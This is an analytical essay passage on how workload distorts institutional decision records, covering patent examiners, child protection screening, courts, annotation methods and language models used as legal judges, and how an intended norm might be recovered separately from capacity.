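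The patent office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner has to find a reason before rejecting it. Hurried examiners should therefore grant more patents, the opposite of what the lenient office does under pressure. Examiners' allotted time falls by roughly half between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points over the same range, after adjusting for years of experience.

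They then predicted that under low load, with every examiner given as many hours as those at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly 20% in relative terms.

The study improves on a simple comparison of busy and quiet months because it compares examiners with themselves, and because the change in time comes from a pay scale, not from a wave of unusual applications. How the office assigns applications also has little to do with whether they deserve a patent.

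But promotion changes more than how much time examiners get. Examiners up to GS-13 must submit their decisions to a supervisor for review. This review changes at GS-14, so some of the extra grants at the top grades may come from lighter review. Promoted examiners are probably also more skilled and need less time. Frakes and Wasserman accept this, but argue that the cuts in time are too large for greater efficiency to justify.

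They also found that an examiner's grant rate fell the longer the examiner stayed at one grade. One explanation is that examiners gradually learn to work within their new hours. If so, a comparison made just after a promotion would exaggerate the lasting effect of having less time.

The prediction is fairly safe because it is based on hours that some examiners actually had. For the same reason, it can't show what examiners would do with as much time as they wanted. Even the GS-7 allotment is a limit, and the grant rate might be lower still without one.

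### What if something else changed too?

The procedure fails if the mix of cases changes with the load, as when publicity brings a child protection agency many minor reports. If the agency receives 100 weak reports on top of its usual 100, and staff still act on 50, the share acted on falls from 50% to 25%. An analyst could mistake this drop for an effect of overload. Adjusting for the recorded features of the reports helps only if those features show that the extra reports are weak. Changes in staffing, such as those caused by illness or a vacancy, are usually safer evidence than changes in the number of cases.

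Norms can also change at the same time as workload. A new minister might hire more officials and tell them to be more generous. One safeguard is to look for a change in workload that later reverses, because a change in the law would rarely come and go on the same dates. If an office loses staff and replaces them two years later, its threshold should rise and then fall. Similarly, reversal rates in the Second Circuit fell with vacancies and recovered with new judges.

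Some offices may never have slack. If Lipsky was right that agencies use extra capacity to serve more people, new demand may take up all the time that added staff provide. The analyst can then either report only a bound on the norm or assume how the threshold would have kept changing if workloads had fallen further.

Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) suggest that patent examiners may develop a style early in their careers and keep it when their office changes. Officials who learned their job during a backlog might continue to skip letters and phone calls after it clears. Their decisions in the first quiet year would then look much like those from a busy one, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the shortcuts were part of the norm.

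Another problem arises when the norm itself depends on how long a case takes. An office with staff to spare might require a merit of 0.5 for a one-hour case and 0.45 for a half-hour case, because longer investigations are more intrusive. If a shortage then adds a shadow price of 0.3 per hour, the thresholds rise to 0.8 and 0.6. An analyst with only the busy period's record would attribute the whole 0.2 gap between these thresholds to the shortage, and so infer a shadow price of 0.4 per hour and a norm of 0.4 for every case, which is too lenient.

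A quiet period would correct this mistake. The gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is part of the norm. If the office never had a quiet period, the smallest gap in the record would be an upper bound on the part of the gap that comes from the norm, just as the lowest threshold is an upper bound on the norm.

### Are slow decisions more careful?

If a record shows how long each decision took, an analyst might skip the natural experiment and train a model on the slow decisions. Some theory supports this. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) analyses a model in which many people gather noisy evidence about the same question until they have enough to choose one of two answers. Some of them lean towards an answer from the start, but in a very large group, the slowest people choose as if they had started with no leaning.

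Even the slowest people can be wrong. They choose the answer that the evidence favours with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θμ/D)), where μ is the strength of the evidence, D is the amount of noise and θ is how much evidence a person requires. This probability is 73% when θμ/D equals 1.

In this model everyone faces the same question, but in a decision record the slow cases are often the hard ones. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that chess players made worse moves, on average, when they thought for longer, apparently because difficult positions take more time. But players with more time left on the clock moved more slowly, and their moves were better than those of other players who thought for equally long. The time available, such as the hours allotted to a patent examiner, is therefore a better measure of load than the time used.

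Researchers can also ask the same person the same question at several time limits. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) did this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* because existing datasets of legal verdicts and academic reviews don't record how long each judgment took. They wanted to know whether a model could use many fast judgments to help predict a smaller number of slow ones.

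More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments across two tasks. In one, they estimated whether one quantity was larger than another. They answered within 15 seconds, then revised their answer after another 60 seconds and again after another 180. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web, with stages lasting 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

The dataset was a poor test. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers expected, so there was little improvement for a model to predict. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. People could also finish early, so some of the "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. Evans and colleagues published the data partly so that others could avoid the same mistakes.

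### Estimating how far someone thinks ahead

An analyst can also model the decision-maker's limits and infer them together with the goal, rather than compare periods. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats a person as running a step-by-step search for the best action and stopping when an unobserved, or "latent", budget runs out.

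Under noisy rationality, by contrast, mistakes are random, and the chance of one depends on how much worse the wrong option is, not on how hard the right option is to find. Suppose someone in a maze usually prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is complicated. If the complicated route is the same length as the simple one, a model with random errors can't explain the change. A model with a limited search budget can, because the person stops searching before finding the route.

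The method works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a search procedure that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer.
2. The model runs the procedure and notes which action it would choose at each stopping point. A single long run covers all the shorter budgets, which keeps the calculation affordable.
3. The model looks for the goals and the spread of budgets that make the observed actions most likely.

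Jacob and colleagues tried it on three tasks. The table shows how often each model predicted correctly.

| Task | Decision-makers | Model with budgets | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step in a maze | Simulated | 44% | 20% (random errors) |
| Working out which colour a speaker means | Human | 84.0% | 83.9% (random errors) |
| Choosing a chess move | Human | 44.2% | 42.1% (imitation) |

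The budgets were plausible. Chess players appeared to search further when they were stronger, when they faced stronger opponents and when the rules gave them more time. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe the colour literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret their words.

The results are less encouraging for recovering a norm than they look in the table. In the maze, the simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the model estimated these budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues infer that its remaining errors came from mistakes about the rewards, which correspond to an institution's norm. The model also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had given it the exact form of the agents' search.

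The chess test used real people, but their goal was already known, since everyone wants to win. The researchers first trained the part of the model that evaluates positions, then kept it fixed. The gain was also only 0.4 percentage points over a rival method that adjusts how much players rely on their first instinct.

To apply the method to a visa office, an analyst would need to describe how officers work through a file. For example, an officer might read the form first, then the bank statements and then the letter, and stop when time runs out. If an officer with a small time budget refuses an applicant whose best evidence is in the letter, the model could attribute the refusal to stopping early. The analyst could then raise the budget in the model to predict what the officer would have decided after reading everything. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the method on institutional records.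 If the description of how officers read files were wrong, the analyst would infer the wrong norms.

### Separating what officials want from what they expect

Whether an officer writes to an applicant for a missing document depends on more than time. One officer may not care what the document would show, and another may care but expect no reply. More time would probably not change what either does, but better information about reply rates might lead the second to write.

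Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, which represent a person as choosing repeatedly among a few actions, guided by goals and by beliefs about what each action will lead to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with inverse reinforcement learning and finds that, in either field, choices alone don't determine both beliefs and goals, so the analyst has to add assumptions or other information.

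An analyst who already knows people's goal can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred players' beliefs about their chances from where they aimed. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained some of the players' poor choices.

More often, analysts assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their goals. This assumption is doubtful for officials who rarely find out what happened to the people they turned away. Many models also fix the value of one action in advance, for example by setting closing a file at zero. If that value is wrong, the model can fit every past decision and still give wrong predictions when conditions change.

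Observing the same person in two environments can replace some of these assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that this identifies the person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. A busy year and a quiet year might qualify, since a letter to an applicant might delay a decision by months in the busy year and by days in the quiet one. The officials' goals would have to be the same in both years.

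Economists also use these models to predict behaviour in conditions that have never occurred. An analyst faces the same task when an office has always been overloaded. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its history offers little evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated their choices under lower taxes. Todd and Wolpin (2006) showed that such predictions can be accurate. They estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, and it correctly predicted how the treated group behaved.

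These successes only modestly support using the models on overloaded officials. Most such models assume that people make the best choice given their beliefs, and Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work covers people who can't. One exception is Hoiles and colleagues (2020), who assume that paying attention takes effort and try to infer both how much effort it takes and what the person's goals are. That approach would suit a hurried officer well, but the applications in the survey mostly concern drivers, consumers and athletes rather than officials with caseloads.

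### Looking for decisions that are hard to predict

In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen proposes using prediction errors to find the cases in which irrelevant influences matter most. If a model can't predict a decision well, the facts of the case may not have pushed the judge strongly towards either outcome. Chen calls this judicial indifference and argues that biases may have more influence in such cases. In an example of such a bias, US asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they granted the previous one.

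The same idea could help locate the effects of load. If an office's threshold alternates between 0.8 and 0.5, a model that isn't given the month will correctly predict the decisions above 0.8 and below 0.5, and all its errors will fall between those values. The lower end of that range is an upper bound on the office's norm, and equals the norm if the office had spare capacity in the quiet months.

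However, the method cannot detect constraint artifacts in an office that is always overloaded, and the office's decisions may be predictable simply because it is consistently busy. If the norm is 0.5 but the threshold stays at 0.8, the model predicts every decision correctly, even though the whole gap is a constraint artifact.

Unpredictable decisions don't prove indifference either. The lenient office isn't indifferent to a case with a merit of 0.65, because it would act on the case if it had time. A model may also fail to predict a decision because the judge considered facts missing from the data. In the US asylum courts, judges with middling grant rates are harder to predict than those who refuse or grant almost every claim. But they hold more hearing sessions than judges who rarely grant asylum, which suggests that many of them consider the details carefully.

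Response times might help distinguish these explanations. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people took longer when the paper's model gave each choice a probability close to 50%. When a decision is hard to predict, a slow one may therefore be a close call, while a quick one is more likely to reflect haste or missing data. Analysts would need to know how long officials worked on each decision, which many institutions don't record. Even on the website, people could leave and come back later, so the researchers excluded every response that took over two minutes.

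### Sharing cases with people who get tired

An institution can also try to reduce the effects of load as they arise. In a method called learning to defer, software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Most versions assume that the person is equally accurate all day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) developed a system that also accounts for how many cases the person has already handled.

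Their simulated worker improves during a short warm-up and then declines. After the warm-up, the worker's accuracy on case *n* is:

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* is its steepness. With a peak of 100% and a floor of 70%, accuracy is 85% at the midpoint. Each case the system passes to the worker makes them a little more tired. The system therefore learns to save the worker for difficult cases, and to handle some of these itself once the worker's accuracy has dropped.

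Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of images, including microscope slides of colon tissue. They measured its average accuracy across different ways of dividing the work between software and worker. It beat the best alternative by 3.0 points on everyday pictures and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. Its advantage depended on how quickly the worker tired. When the system was trained for the worker's fatigue pattern, the gain on the everyday pictures was 0.8 points for a worker who stayed accurate and 5.0 points for one who tired rapidly.

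All the workers in these tests were simulated, but one test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The researchers applied that curve to a simulated worker classifying the colon slides, and the system again did better than the alternatives.

In the simulation, every case tires the worker equally, and a tired worker picks among the wrong answers at random. Both assumptions would be doubtful in a court or welfare office. Officials under pressure may instead favour whichever outcome is quickest, so their errors would all lean in one direction. A system designed for random errors might not detect this bias.

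An agency that used such a system could keep some decisions made by tired officials out of its future records. But to train the system, Zhang and colleagues needed the correct label for every image. For some of the medical images, they used the majority view of several experts as the correct label. A welfare agency would also have to establish the right decision in many cases before it could train its own system.

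## Whose judgment counts as the intended norm, and can it be collected afresh?

An institution that can't recover its norm from old decisions could ask people to judge some cases again under better conditions and train a model on their answers. Those people would need to know which standard to apply. So far, the intended norm has meant the standard an institution would apply with enough time and staff. Officials who sort cases under pressure and the politicians who fund them could object to that definition.

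The wording of the question also affects the labels. In experiments with simple rules, annotators asked about the facts produced noticeably harsher results than annotators asked whether someone had broken the rule. Every other source of labels, including appeals and language models, has its own bias.

### Three answers for one referral

Suppose a teacher tells a child protection hotline that a seven-year-old often comes to school hungry. State law requires a visit whenever a report, if true, would amount to neglect, as this one would. The county has investigators for only 20 of every 100 reports, so its screeners give the visits to infants and injured children. For this child, they would phone the school and tell the family about a food programme. The county's leaders, who set the budget, have told the agency to visit only when someone alleges physical harm and to close all other reports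 the same day.

| Standard | Question for an annotator | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The law applied with enough time | Would you visit if you had as long as you needed? | Visit |
| Priorities that officials would defend | Should this family get one of the 20 visits? | Phone the school, no visit |
| The policy of those who fund the agency | What do the county's instructions require? | Close |

The best argument for using the law, applied with enough time, as the standard is that the law makes no exception for busy weeks. Legislators wrote a duty to visit, and a child is just as hungry in a week when other children have been hurt. The standard also treats like cases alike, so a report in March gets the same answer as an identical one in July. However, it is unclear how much time is enough, because an investigator could always speak to one more neighbour. In addition, some legal rules already allow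 for scarcity, perhaps including the rule that visa applicants must prove their own case.

Officials can reply that nobody has ever decided cases with unlimited time. Spending an hour with the hungry child's family takes that hour from another family, and ignoring the other family doesn't make a screener more principled. Doctors who treat a heart attack before a broken wrist are practising good medicine. On this view, a pattern can be a constraint artifact and still be right. It would disappear if the agency hired more staff, but until then the staff ought to follow it.

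This argument doesn't justify everything in the record. A reasonable test is whether officials would be willing to give their reason to the person affected. "We visit infants first" passes this test, but "you were eleventh in the session" and "a refusal took less typing" do not. The record mixes priorities that officials would defend with shortcuts that nobody would, so an analyst who wants only the priorities has to ask officials for them.

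The democratic argument for following the funders is that people who set budgets and quotas usually answer to voters, while screeners and software developers do not. A county that pays for 20 visits per 100 reports can expect 80 families to get none. An analyst who removes the effect of that decision from the data substitutes their own view of how much protection to buy for the county's. Similarly, the IRS's focus on refundable credits was partly a policy choice.

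But a budget is poor evidence of what anyone wanted in a particular case. Arizona's legislators required every report to be investigated when the agency lacked the staff to do it, and the statute was a more explicit instruction than the budget. Treating the funders' preferences as the norm is hardest to defend in courts, where a judge is supposed to apply the law even if the government would prefer another result. The quota for US immigration judges shows that a target for speed can also favour one side.

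### Judicial and managerial views of courts

Courts face the same disagreement. On a judicial view, a judge owes each case the best decision the facts and the law allow. On a managerial view, a court has limited hours to share among everyone waiting, and a judge who spends a week on one claim takes that week from other people.

Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, similarly distinguish doing justice in the case at hand from making fewer errors in the long run. They compare this to a bank loan. The bank wants to limit its losses across all borrowers, so it can sensibly rely on statistics about each type of borrower, but the customer wants it to consider whatever makes them different from their type.

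Suppose a court has 100 hours and 100 cases. A four-hour hearing produces the right result 98% of the time and a one-hour hearing 90% of the time. With long hearings, the court decides 25 cases, makes half a mistake on average, and leaves 75 people waiting. With short ones, it decides all 100 cases and makes ten mistakes on average. Which is better depends on how much waiting harms those 75 people. Waiting may matter little in a dispute over an old invoice but a great deal to someone in custody.

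Bex and Prakken consider the choice a matter of legal policy, and think that most legal procedures aim at individual justice. If a court did decide to minimise errors overall, they see no objection in principle to following an algorithm's predictions, provided that doing so is shown to reduce errors. This is hard to show from court decisions alone, because if every judge followed the algorithm, its measured accuracy would rise to 100% even if many of its predictions were legally wrong. Whichever aim it chooses, a court therefore needs some labels that don't come from its ordinary decisions.

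### Asking about facts and asking about rules

One way to collect such labels is to ask annotators which facts are present and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether something breaks the rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

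The researchers used 2,000 images or short texts for each code. Twenty online workers gave descriptive labels for each item. They said whether each of the three features was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any feature. Twenty workers also gave normative labels for each item. They read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

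The share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed between the two procedures by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs, although logically the procedures should agree. The factual questions usually produced the higher share. For example, 12 out of 20 people might call a dog large while only eight say that it breaks a ban on large dogs. A system that follows the majority would then exclude the dog under the descriptive labels and admit it under the normative ones.

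The two sets of labels differed most often in borderline cases. They differed significantly for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals whose features the workers disagreed about. Among all comments, they differed significantly for only 3.5%.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the descriptive group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office. Wording the normative question in terms of compliance rather than violation made no significant difference, and neither did having workers judge before rather than after they listed the facts. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer would count against someone, because a wrong accusation can do harm.

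Balagopalan and colleagues also found this gap in models trained on each set of labels. When tested on normative judgments, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved it by only 2.1%.

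The annotators were online workers who judged invented rules, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. Officials judging real applicants might show a larger or smaller gap. The comparison also treats the normative answer as correct, and someone who thinks a rule means exactly what its text says could call the gap leniency.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about substituting the facts in a decision record for judgment. Abigail Ocran's visa entry noted that she had little travel history and relied on someone else's money. Software that turned those two facts into a refusal would skip the judgment the officer was supposed to make. The annotators in the study also knew nothing of any backlog, so their answers come closest to how the law would be applied with enough time. To learn what people would prioritize under scarcity, researchers would need to ask a different question,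 such as which 20 of 100 families should get a visit.

### Learning from cases on which experts agree

New labels are expensive, so it would help to find trustworthy judgments already in the record. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from officials where nearly all of them would decide alike, and from later outcomes everywhere else. They used 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's child protection hotline from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk score. Only one worker had decided each call, so the researchers had to infer agreement:

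1. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions.
2. They kept the calls for which the model gave one decision a probability of at least 95%.
3. They checked that this confidence did not come from only a few workers. To do so, they estimated how the prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more.
4. For the calls that passed, they used the workers' decision as the label. For the rest, they used the outcome, which was whether the child entered foster care within two years.
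5. They trained a new model on the combined labels.

Compared with a model trained on foster care placements alone, the new model gave higher scores to families whose allegations investigators later substantiated and to families who received services. It predicted placements about as well. The workers had apparently recognised some kinds of risk that don't end in a child's removal.

The method assumes that expert agreement signals correctness, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge nobody can check from the record alone. They simulated 20 experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority, and scored models on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model trained only on outcomes scored 0.795. The combined method scored 0.816 when half the experts turned away every woman, but 0.602 when all of them did.

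Overload can cause the same failure, because everyone in an office works under the same shortage. Allegheny County had the resources to investigate only about 40% of calls. The overloaded office in the running example acts only on cases with a merit above 0.8, so every official there refuses a case with a merit of 0.7. The method would treat that refusal as expert knowledge.

De-Arteaga and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method labels the kinds of case that officials always refuse, for which no outcomes exist. In an overloaded office, these labels are the most likely to be wrong. The researchers also suggest checking for bias by comparing how often the model selects people from different groups, but this check would not detect a shortage that makes the office equally strict with every group.

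They describe a variant that would suit overloaded offices better, in which the analyst learns only from acceptances or only from refusals. If refusing is quicker and officials still consistently accept a certain kind of case in their busiest months, that kind of case very probably meets the norm, so the analyst could learn from consistent acceptances and ignore consistent refusals. US patent examiners seem to grant more patents when they are short of time, so in their case the analyst should learn from consistent refusals and ignore consistent grants.

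### Deciding a sample again without hurry

An institution could instead draw 500 old cases at random, hide the original decisions, and give each file to three officials, who would each spend an hour on it. That would take 1,500 hours, a little under a year's work for one person, and would estimate the share of cases that deserve action to within four or five percentage points. Comparing the new decisions with the old ones would also show which way the original officials had erred in different kinds of case.

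The sample has to include cases that officials refused or never opened, which Canada's checks on likely visa approvals leave out. The IRS's random audits come closest to this.

A panel with more time can read a file more carefully, but the file may lack information the panel needs, such as a bank statement that a hurried officer never requested. To get it, the panel would need the institution's permission to contact applicants, many of whom will be hard to find after several years. It is therefore better to draw the sample from new cases, before applicants' circumstances change.

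Reviewing officials who learned their job during a backlog may keep using its shortcuts, while outside reviewers may not know the law. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that qualified reviewers are scarce and that the data are often sensitive.

Reviewers may also get tired, as the Israeli parole judges perhaps did, so short sessions should help. Giving each reviewer the files in a different random order would stop the same cases from always coming last, although any drift towards refusal as reviewers tire would remain.

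When the three reviewers disagree, the institution should keep all three votes, because a single label of "approve" doesn't distinguish a case that two of them would approve from one that all three would.

### Appeals and written reasons

Appeals give the analyst second decisions without extra work, but they can be very rare, as they were among the Israeli small claims. People usually appeal because they lost, so appeals reveal little about undeserved approvals. They also leave out people who missed the deadline or couldn't afford a lawyer.

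An unsuccessful appeal is weak evidence that the original decision was right, because the reviewing court may have no power to reweigh the evidence, as in Ocran's case, or may itself be overloaded. A reversal is much better evidence of a mistake. Analysts can use reversals to test a model meant to apply the norm, but they can't assume that reversals are a fair sample of all mistakes.

Decision records often lack written reasons, which might reveal the norm more directly. Balagopalan and colleagues note that many agencies give no reasons unless someone challenges the decision. In other offices, software supplies the wording, as Chinook can for visa refusals. Even carefully written reasons can come after the decision. US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the justification.

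The reasons judges give also tend to leave out the backlog, since a judge is unlikely to write that a claim failed because the queue was long. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner called this public reasoning the "official story" of law and warned that AI models learn it without learning what actually influences judges.

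That gap is partly useful for finding the intended norm. An institution's reasons show which considerations it is willing to defend, which is a good start on deciding what a model should take into account. They are less useful for deciding how strong a case must be. American appeals courts quoted the same standards of review before and during the surge in immigration cases, but reversed fewer decisions once it began.

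### Giving the rule to a language model

A language model can decide a case from the rule and the facts, without being given any past decisions. It costs little to run and doesn't get tired. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy had some influence on the judges.

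In another of Posner's experiments, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account, while the models made none. But Posner doesn't consider this a clear win for the models. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

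A rule's text and its purpose can also conflict. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of an apartment owner who bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as written but doesn't defeat its purpose. People rely on both text and purpose when they judge such cases. The language models in the study gave less varied answers than people did, so asking one model 20 times would make a disputed case look more settled than it is.

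More recent results suggest that models can err in either direction. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests for two opposite faults: applying rules too rigidly and using discretion without grounding.

| Model | Neither fault | Too rigid | Ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent that searches legal sources | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
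| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The two commercial models, Gemini and Claude, were more often too rigid than too free, which fits Posner's findings. The three open-weight models, at the bottom of the table, were more often too free. The agent with legal search almost never used ungrounded discretion, but it was too rigid in nearly a fifth of cases.

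In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average, they got 72% of the facts right but scored below 40% on legal reasoning. Models have improved quickly, so these scores are probably out of date. Another language model also graded the exams, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. That finding may hold for longer, so an institution that uses one model to check another's labels should compare some of the results with human judgments.

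Even a model that sees only the rule and the facts may have learned from old decisions during its training. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, to produce 177,100 versions. It then tested how 16 models sentenced the defendants. Details that should have made no difference often changed the sentence, and many of the changes consistently favoured one group. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased.

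Hu and colleagues point out that higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might learn to give a longer sentence just because a higher court is involved. They didn't test workload, but a model could learn the habits of busy courts in the same way.

Where the law leaves room for choice, the answer can depend on which model is used. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could get full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. This result supports Pruss and Allen's argument in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that language models do not make legal interpretation more objective.

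A language model is therefore more useful as a second reader than as the source of the norm. It could read every file in a record and mark those where its answer differs from the official's. A human panel could then review the marked files, along with a random sample of the rest in case the model and the officials made the same mistake.

### Can models tell "would" from "should"?

A model can help with this only if it distinguishes what an official would decide from what the official should decide. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction in cases of discrimination rather than overload. Its benchmark contains 697 scenarios in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each describes two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. The researchers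 asked six models who was likely to do better and, separately, who should do better.

The score is the share of "should" answers that treat the two people equally, minus the share of "likely" answers that do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated them equally in 79% of its "should" answers and about 24% of its "likely" answers, for a score of +0.55, the highest of the six. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because in most areas it treated them equally in answering both questions, and in the rest it did so more often in its "likely" answers.

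In the hiring and housing scenarios, the average score across models was close to zero. The "should" question there required the model to select one person, much as an overloaded office has to choose between deserving cases. The result is partly due to the scoring, because equal treatment in those scenarios means refusing to choose. But when the models did choose, all six tended to favour whoever was listed first. An institution that uses a model to rank files should therefore vary their order.

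The scores also depend on wording. In a simplified version of the questions, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average score by up to 0.46. A high score shows that a model responds differently to the two questions, but not that its "should" answers match any institution's norm.

Researchers could adapt the benchmark to test the effect of workload by giving a model the same file twice, once with ten cases waiting and once with 1,000. If the target is the law applied with enough time, the longer queue may change the model's answer about what officials would do, but it shouldn't change its answer about what they should do. If the target is defensible priorities, both answers may change.

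### Learning merit and capacity separately

Better labels can make an overloaded office perform worse. Suppose a panel finds that 50 of every 100 cases deserve action, but the office can still handle only 20. A model trained on the panel's yes-or-no labels recommends all 50, and officials take the first 20 to arrive. In the running example, where the benefit of acting is merit minus 0.5, those 20 cases produce an average benefit of 0.25, or 5 in total. A model that imitated the old record would have chosen the 20 strongest cases, which produce an average of 0.4, or 8 in total.

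The office can avoid this by learning merit and capacity separately:

1. A panel scores how strongly the rules support action in each case, without considering workload.
2. The office measures how long different kinds of case take.
3. Whoever has the legal authority sets the norm's threshold and the order of priority, and publishes both.
4. Software calculates from current staffing how many cases the office can reach.
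5. The office records deserving cases that it can't reach as "not reached" instead of "refused".

If the panel gives the hungry child's referral a merit score of 0.7, the entry is "deserves a visit, not reached" while the agency can handle only 20% of cases. Once the agency can handle 35%, the threshold falls to 0.65 and the child gets a visit. The model doesn't need retraining, because the child's score hasn't changed.

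People would still disagree about whose judgment counts, but they could see where each choice enters the process. Funders would affect how many cases the agency reaches, but not its assessment of any child. If funders wanted fewer visits even with ample staff, someone would have to raise the published threshold.

Officials would still have to defend their order of priority. Weighing each case's benefit against the hours it takes produces the most total benefit, but it pushes long investigations to the back of the queue. A child protection agency might prefer to take the most serious cases first, however long they take, or to draw lots between similar ones.

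There are practical objections too. Courts can't put off claims forever, and Pennsylvania's child protection agencies must investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, so a published threshold there could decide only which cases get a longer examination. A tax authority that published its exact threshold would tell people how much they could safely hide, so it might publish the method and keep the number secret.

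Agencies may also fear the phrase "not reached". Arizona's "not investigated" label caused a scandal, although it presumably made the neglected reports easier to find afterwards. Finally, a single score may not capture merit, because a grave report can be poorly supported. A panel might need to score gravity and evidence separately, which would take more of the office's already scarce time.
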